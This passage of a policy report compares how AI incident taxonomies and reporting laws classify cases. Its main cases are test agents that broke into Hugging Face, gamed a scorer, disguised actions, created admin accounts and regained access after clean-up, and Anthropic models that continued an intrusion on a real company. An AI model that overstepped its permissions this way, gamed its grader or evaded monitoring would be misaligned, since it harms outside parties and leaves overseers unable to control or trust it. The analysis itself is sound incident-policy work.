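Anthropic's incidents fall into different categories. The research model's intrusion was a mistake, because the model lacked a fact about its surroundings and stopped when it worked that fact out. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake at first, but its conduct became misalignment when it recognized a real company and carried on. Two of its four runs are less clear, because it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It did not know, in the everyday sense, that it was doing harm. But it explained away the evidence available to it, and an overseer who had read its reasoning and knew that the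 machine was online would have stopped it. Google DeepMind's broad notion of knowing seems to favour misalignment here, though not decisively.

The MIT repository's intent label depends on what the AI system expected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face expected to get in, so that harm counts as intentional. Mythos 5 stole credentials from a security company it did not know existed, so the harm to that company counts as unintentional, even though the package was malicious by design.

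Under Singapore's framework, the classification depends instead on whether the action was authorised. OpenAI's instructions restricted each agent to one weakness in one program, so attacking Hugging Face was clearly an unauthorised action. Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden text, so Claude arguably broke no instruction. Its actions were still unauthorised, because Anthropic had no right to permit an attack on someone else's systems.

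### Did anyone regain control?

Hugging Face shut out the remaining intruders on 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked them to its own agents. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. There was a clear path to regaining control, so the intrusions were not a loss of control as the 2026 International AI Safety Report defines it.

Control over the agents came back partly by luck. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs.

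In an earlier clean-up, on 6 July, OpenAI had removed one message board, but agents built new ones within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. This persistence is a good reason to classify the case as a bounded loss of control rather than deviation, the lowest grade in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

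None of the accounts mentions an injury, so the duty in California's reporting law to report a harmful loss of control would not apply. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained actions that agents had disguised as something else. The disguises they found were small experiments, meant to help fool an automated scorer rather than people. Lawyers could argue about whether a scorer is a "control" and how much the risk rose.

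OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors, but the independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

### Was the test at fault?

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy traffic then knocked out an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of its incident response had not realized how much the messages between agents mattered. Axios headlined its 2026 article on these failures *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

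Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's scheme puts missed warnings under organizational risks, but the agents were also gaming a score, which falls under rogue AIs. The paper usually classifies an incident by the earlier failure. It isn't obvious which came first here, because the rewards for cheating and the first overlooked messages both predate the attack.

The set-up affected the models' behaviour. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. But this does not show that the test caused the tendency, because a sensible prompt could also suppress a tendency the models already had.

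The same doubt applies to Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. The institute's testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorized actions there, which a misconfigured connection cannot explain. This is only one case, but it is the closest available check on whether the open connection was the whole problem.

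Ezell and colleagues' method allows an incident to have several types of cause. In these incidents, rewards for cheating were a system factor, impossible tasks and false statements about internet access were contextual factors, and the decision to continue after noticing a limit was a cognitive error.

### Reckless pursuit of a task or early power-seeking?

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI calls its agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. On this view, the agents were reckless, breaking into systems to complete the tasks they were given.

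The best evidence for recklessness is how closely the agents' interest followed the score. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive for about 60. One leading agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after a search found no connection with its test. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents waited for the service to come back or told the others that the route was closed. An agent that valued access for its own sake would presumably have tried harder to keep it.

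Other findings fit power-seeking better. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents created administrator accounts for themselves in OpenAI's systems, and responders later removed 22 of these accounts. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success so that the group could learn more. One had a very large budget left when the others persuaded it to sacrifice its run. This is hard to describe as reckless pursuit of an assigned task, because the agent undermined its own task to make a group of agents more capable.

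Other explanations for the sacrifices are that OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate and that many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The classifications are also uncertain, because the investigators had no time to check them in detail and the system that produced them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

Much of the disagreement is about whether wanting power only as a means counts as power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks power is useful for almost any objective, so he would expect early power-seeking to look like this, with agents collecting access because it might help their scores. If power-seeking means taking more control or resources than the assigned task calls for, gaining administrator access to another company's systems surely qualifies. But under that definition, almost any reckless agent that oversteps its permissions would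 also be seeking power, which would leave little difference between recklessness and power-seeking.

The intrusions provide little evidence of what such agents do with access they no longer need for their task, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

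## Where the schemes conflict, and what follows

The table below classifies six behaviours under five of the schemes. Many placements are inferences from a scheme's definitions, and "probably" marks the least certain. Critch and Russell's decision tree has no column because it classifies by what a system's creators expected rather than by what the system did.

| Behaviour | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | MIT domains | Singapore's framework |
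|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Mistake, unless training rewarded guessing | Malfunction (reliability) | No clear group | Misinformation | Erroneous action, if the agent acts on them |
| Biased decisions | Misalignment | Out of scope | Rogue AIs (proxy gaming) | Discrimination and toxicity | Biased or unfair action |
| Specification gaming | Misalignment | Malfunction, probably under loss of control | Rogue AIs (proxy gaming) | AI goals in conflict with human ones | Probably erroneous action |
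| Destructive side effect | Depends on what the system knew | Malfunction (reliability) | Probably organizational risks | Lack of capability or robustness | Disruption to connected systems |
| Breach of a stated limit | Probably misalignment | Malfunction, but neither section fits well | Probably rogue AIs | Goal conflict or lack of capability | Unauthorised action |
| Failure among several agents | Usually structural risk | Malfunction (reliability) | Probably organizational risks | Multi-agent risks | Depends on the effect |

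The schemes disagree less than they appear to. No row has the same answer in every column, but the schemes differ in several ways, and only some of these are real conflicts.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two schemes sometimes use the same term for different things, as with "systemic risk". In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use it for effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Under EU law, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, therefore lists loss of control and cyber offence as systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use. A compliance officer who had read only their report might start by studying unemployment, although the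 Code requires an assessment of biological weapons.

Bias is a different problem because the schemes mean roughly the same thing by it but classify it differently. Google DeepMind treats a biased loan model as misaligned, the 2025 International AI Safety Report classed it as a malfunction, and the MIT repository gives bias its own domain. The EU Code lists discriminatory bias as a "model propensity", a possible source of systemic risk. The same list includes hallucination, unreliable performance, misalignment with human intent and poor coordination with other AI systems, so all six behaviours in the table could be causes of risk rather than risks. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act also treats a model's reliability and fairness as conditions that influence systemic risk.

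The Code's list also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. This is close to what Anthropic calls recklessness, and it may be the best official description of an agent that damages someone else's property to finish a job.

Much of the rest of the table reflects different choices about which cause to single out. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes two of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database: Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers the technical causes of an incident, and one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which covers the harm. The same incident could correctly be entered as "unrepresentative data" in the first and "discrimination" in the second. The different explanations of the hospital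 deletion are also compatible, and conflict only if somebody has to pick one, as coders for the MIT repository do.

Finally, a scheme can exclude a case because the harm is too small. Singapore's framework covers an appointment made for the wrong date, while Google DeepMind considers only harm that is significant for humanity. Thresholds are reasonable for setting priorities, but the people who use them overlook small failures that might have warned them of a large one.

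### Which consequences have evidence?

The best-supported consequence is that incident counts aren't comparable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor. The monitor starts from clusters of news articles that nobody has filtered for harm or hazard. It tends to pick up composite stories as well as single incidents, and the database sometimes gives one title to a group of related events. The two probably draw on much the same news, so a difference in their totals could easily come from how they divide that news into incidents.

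*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, makes the stronger claim that inconsistent taxonomies cause people to report fewer incidents in critical infrastructure. It also blames voluntary participation and the general-purpose design of existing archives. The claim about taxonomies is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. Voluntary participation seems the more likely cause, since a company that doesn't want to disclose an incident can choose not to report it even when the taxonomy is clear.

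The worry that a wrong label leads to the wrong safeguard rests on individual cases. Commentators first blamed the Uber crash on the car's vision instead of the disabled brake, and OpenAI first called the attack on Hugging Face a security incident. But OpenAI investigated and found the rewards for cheating, which it could have done under any label. A wrong label does harm when people stop investigating once they have it, and nobody knows how often that happens.

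Subjects with their own heading in a taxonomy seem to get more research, both in Google DeepMind's research plan and in governments' tests of advanced models. It is unclear whether the headings cause this, because people may leave out subjects they already don't plan to study. Adding a heading may also change little by itself, as with the Shanghai framework's class for accidents.

The last consequence, that categories let developers and users pass responsibility to each other, has mostly been argued rather than shown. Dobbe raised this concern about the word "unintended". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* at least leaves room for it, because nothing in the act stops a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm in an incident. A developer who could call a deletion "user error" would have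 an obvious reason to do so. However, defendants in most kinds of lawsuit could already blame somebody else long before AI taxonomies existed.

### What developers have to report

Reporting duties are the clearest test of whether categories matter, because a company either has to file a report or doesn't. The EU, California and New York each have one for developers of advanced models. The EU's legal duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Code of Practice fills in the details. Article 73 sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. California's rules below come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, New York amended its law in March 2026 to follow California's more closely, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

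| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same four triggers as California |
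| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Is suspicion enough? | Yes, if the model's role is reasonably likely | Probably not | Yes, with a reasonable belief |
| Cause of the incident | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Only a short, plain statement of what happened | Only a short, plain statement of what happened |

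New York's legislators won a shorter reporting deadline than the governor wanted. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed California's 15 days, and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The deadline applies only to events on the list of reportable incidents.

The EU's list is mostly about harm. The AI Act's wording is "incident or malfunctioning" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), so nobody has to decide whether the AI system malfunctioned. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 interprets both words broadly. The guidance's examples include misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

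The opening findings of California's law mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", the same terms the International AI Safety Report uses, but the definitions that create duties leave out ordinary malfunctions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York's findings omit the reference to malfunctions.

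### A deletion and an intrusion

Suppose an agent running on an advanced model deletes a furniture company's order records by mistake. Nobody is hurt, but rebuilding the records costs $3 million.

Under the EU Code, the classification depends on whether this is serious harm to property. Three million dollars seems serious for a furniture company, but the Code has no definition that makes clear whether records count as property. If they do, the developer has 15 days to report the incident after learning that its model was involved. If the company restores the records from a backup that afternoon, the event is probably a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report near misses separately, and they include data on them only when a pattern seems connected to a serious incident they are already reporting.

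The developer also has to learn of the deletion before it can report it. The furniture company probably bought its agent from another firm that pays for access to the model, and neither has signed the Code. Signatories therefore promise to look through media reports and incident databases, and to make it easier for such firms to report to them. Whether an incident database classifies a deletion as an incident could then affect whether a regulator hears of it.

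California's law defines property more clearly, as tangible or intangible, so records would probably count. But they would have to be worth over $1 billion, and even a $2 billion deletion would most likely not qualify if the agent had permission to delete things, because the law covers only the kinds of conduct it lists. The result is the same under New York's law, which also specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

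Now suppose an agent in a hacking test breaks into an outside company's servers and copies some passwords, and nobody is injured.

The EU Code seems to cover this, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives "cyberattacks" as an example. The developer would have five days to report it. But where the Code uses a term that Article 3 of the AI Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, and its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also harms people, property, infrastructure or rights, and that the five days are just a shorter deadline for those cases. That reading would make the Code's separate entry for breaches much less useful, so a cautious company would file the report.

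In California and New York, the intrusion would probably not need a report. Both laws list cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the damage here is far too small to qualify. The only other possible ground is deception, which requires no injury but would apply only if the agent hid something from its developer. Both laws exempt deception in a test designed to elicit it, but a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption might not cover an agent that tampered with its developer's monitoring during one. The company would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

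In a third case, the duty to report depends on which taxonomy's definition of loss of control is used. Suppose the hospital agent reads the note forbidding deletion but deletes the appointment records anyway, and one patient who misses treatment is injured. California and New York both require a report if loss of control of an advanced model causes bodily injury, but neither law defines loss of control. Bengio and colleagues would not call this a loss of control, but the EU Code's description includes losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, which the staff evidently could not do here. The company would therefore have to report the injury only if the EU Code's description applied, and no court has yet had to choose between the two definitions.

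These rules will also produce official counts that measure different things. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, and New York's summaries begin in 2028. Both states exempt the individual reports from public-records law, so outsiders won't be able to reclassify them. In the EU, developers may add similar incidents to the report on the first one, so the loss of records at forty hospitals in one week could appear as one report.

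### Ways to reconcile the schemes

One proposal is to allow each case more than one label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes an archive of failures by AI agents in which each record within its scope is assigned one or more of the mechanisms in OWASP's list, and records that the list doesn't cover are marked. Each record also keeps a permanent identifier, separate from its classification, so experts can reclassify a case without losing track of it. This separation comes from cybersecurity, where a specific vulnerability has a CVE number and a separate list, CWE, describes general types of weakness.

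Giving an incident more than one label makes the totals harder to use. If an archive has 100 deletions, with 70 labelled as tool misuse and 50 as rogue agents, at least 20 have both labels, and a reader who adds up the bars in a chart will count them twice. Coders also have more decisions to make and more chances to disagree. A manager with money for one safeguard still has to decide which category to address.

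Shared vocabularies that software can read would help people compare labels from different archives. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, most taxonomies have been published only as research papers, without the standard formats that would let other databases link to their terms. This is worth fixing, but somebody would still have to decide which terms match. Google DeepMind's "mistake" and Singapore's "erroneous action" are not the same thing, and software that treated them as equivalent would make the error harder to notice.

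Another option is to record cause and severity separately. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation method that sorts causes into four levels: the organization's influence, unsafe supervision, the conditions beforehand, and the unsafe act itself. An AI archive that used a similar method could file a trivial deletion and a disastrous one under the same cause, and researchers could check whether the trivial ones tend to come first. The EU Code partly does this through its root cause analysis, and its signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years.

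This is probably the most useful remedy for preventing the next incident, but also the most demanding. It needs the confidential logs that public archives lack, and investigators who can read them. Ezell and colleagues noted that, in an earlier draft of the Code, the EU had not explained how to do a root cause analysis or what information it should use. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy suits short, incomplete or noisy reports, which makes it practical but limits how far back it can trace a cause. Even with separate fields, a regulator still needs a threshold for deciding which events are serious enough to report.

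Governments could instead add a separate class for accidents to their lists of severe risks. The gap would then be hard to overlook, and California's definition of catastrophic risk would cover an agent that killed 200 people through an honest error, which it now excludes. But governments would have to decide what belongs in the class. If it excludes misalignment, companies will have to establish what an agent knew before they can file a form, and they will have a reason to conclude that it knew nothing. If it includes every unintended harm, it will bring back the broad 2016 sense of "accident". The EU has no such class but still requires reports of many accidents, because its rules list the harms to report. That seems the better model for a reporting law, although it doesn't make laboratories test for accidents beforehand.

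The easiest remedy is to leave the schemes as they are. Engineers, archivists and lawyers have different jobs, and Sidhu and colleagues are right that a single taxonomy would serve some of them badly. But separate schemes make work harder for anyone who has to move between them, especially when legislators borrow a term without its definition, as California and New York did with "loss of control". A sentence defining the term in each law would fix that without changing any taxonomy. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but that review doesn't have to cover loss of control. In New York, the office that receives the reports can recommend changes to any part of the law, but its first yearly report isn't due until 2028.
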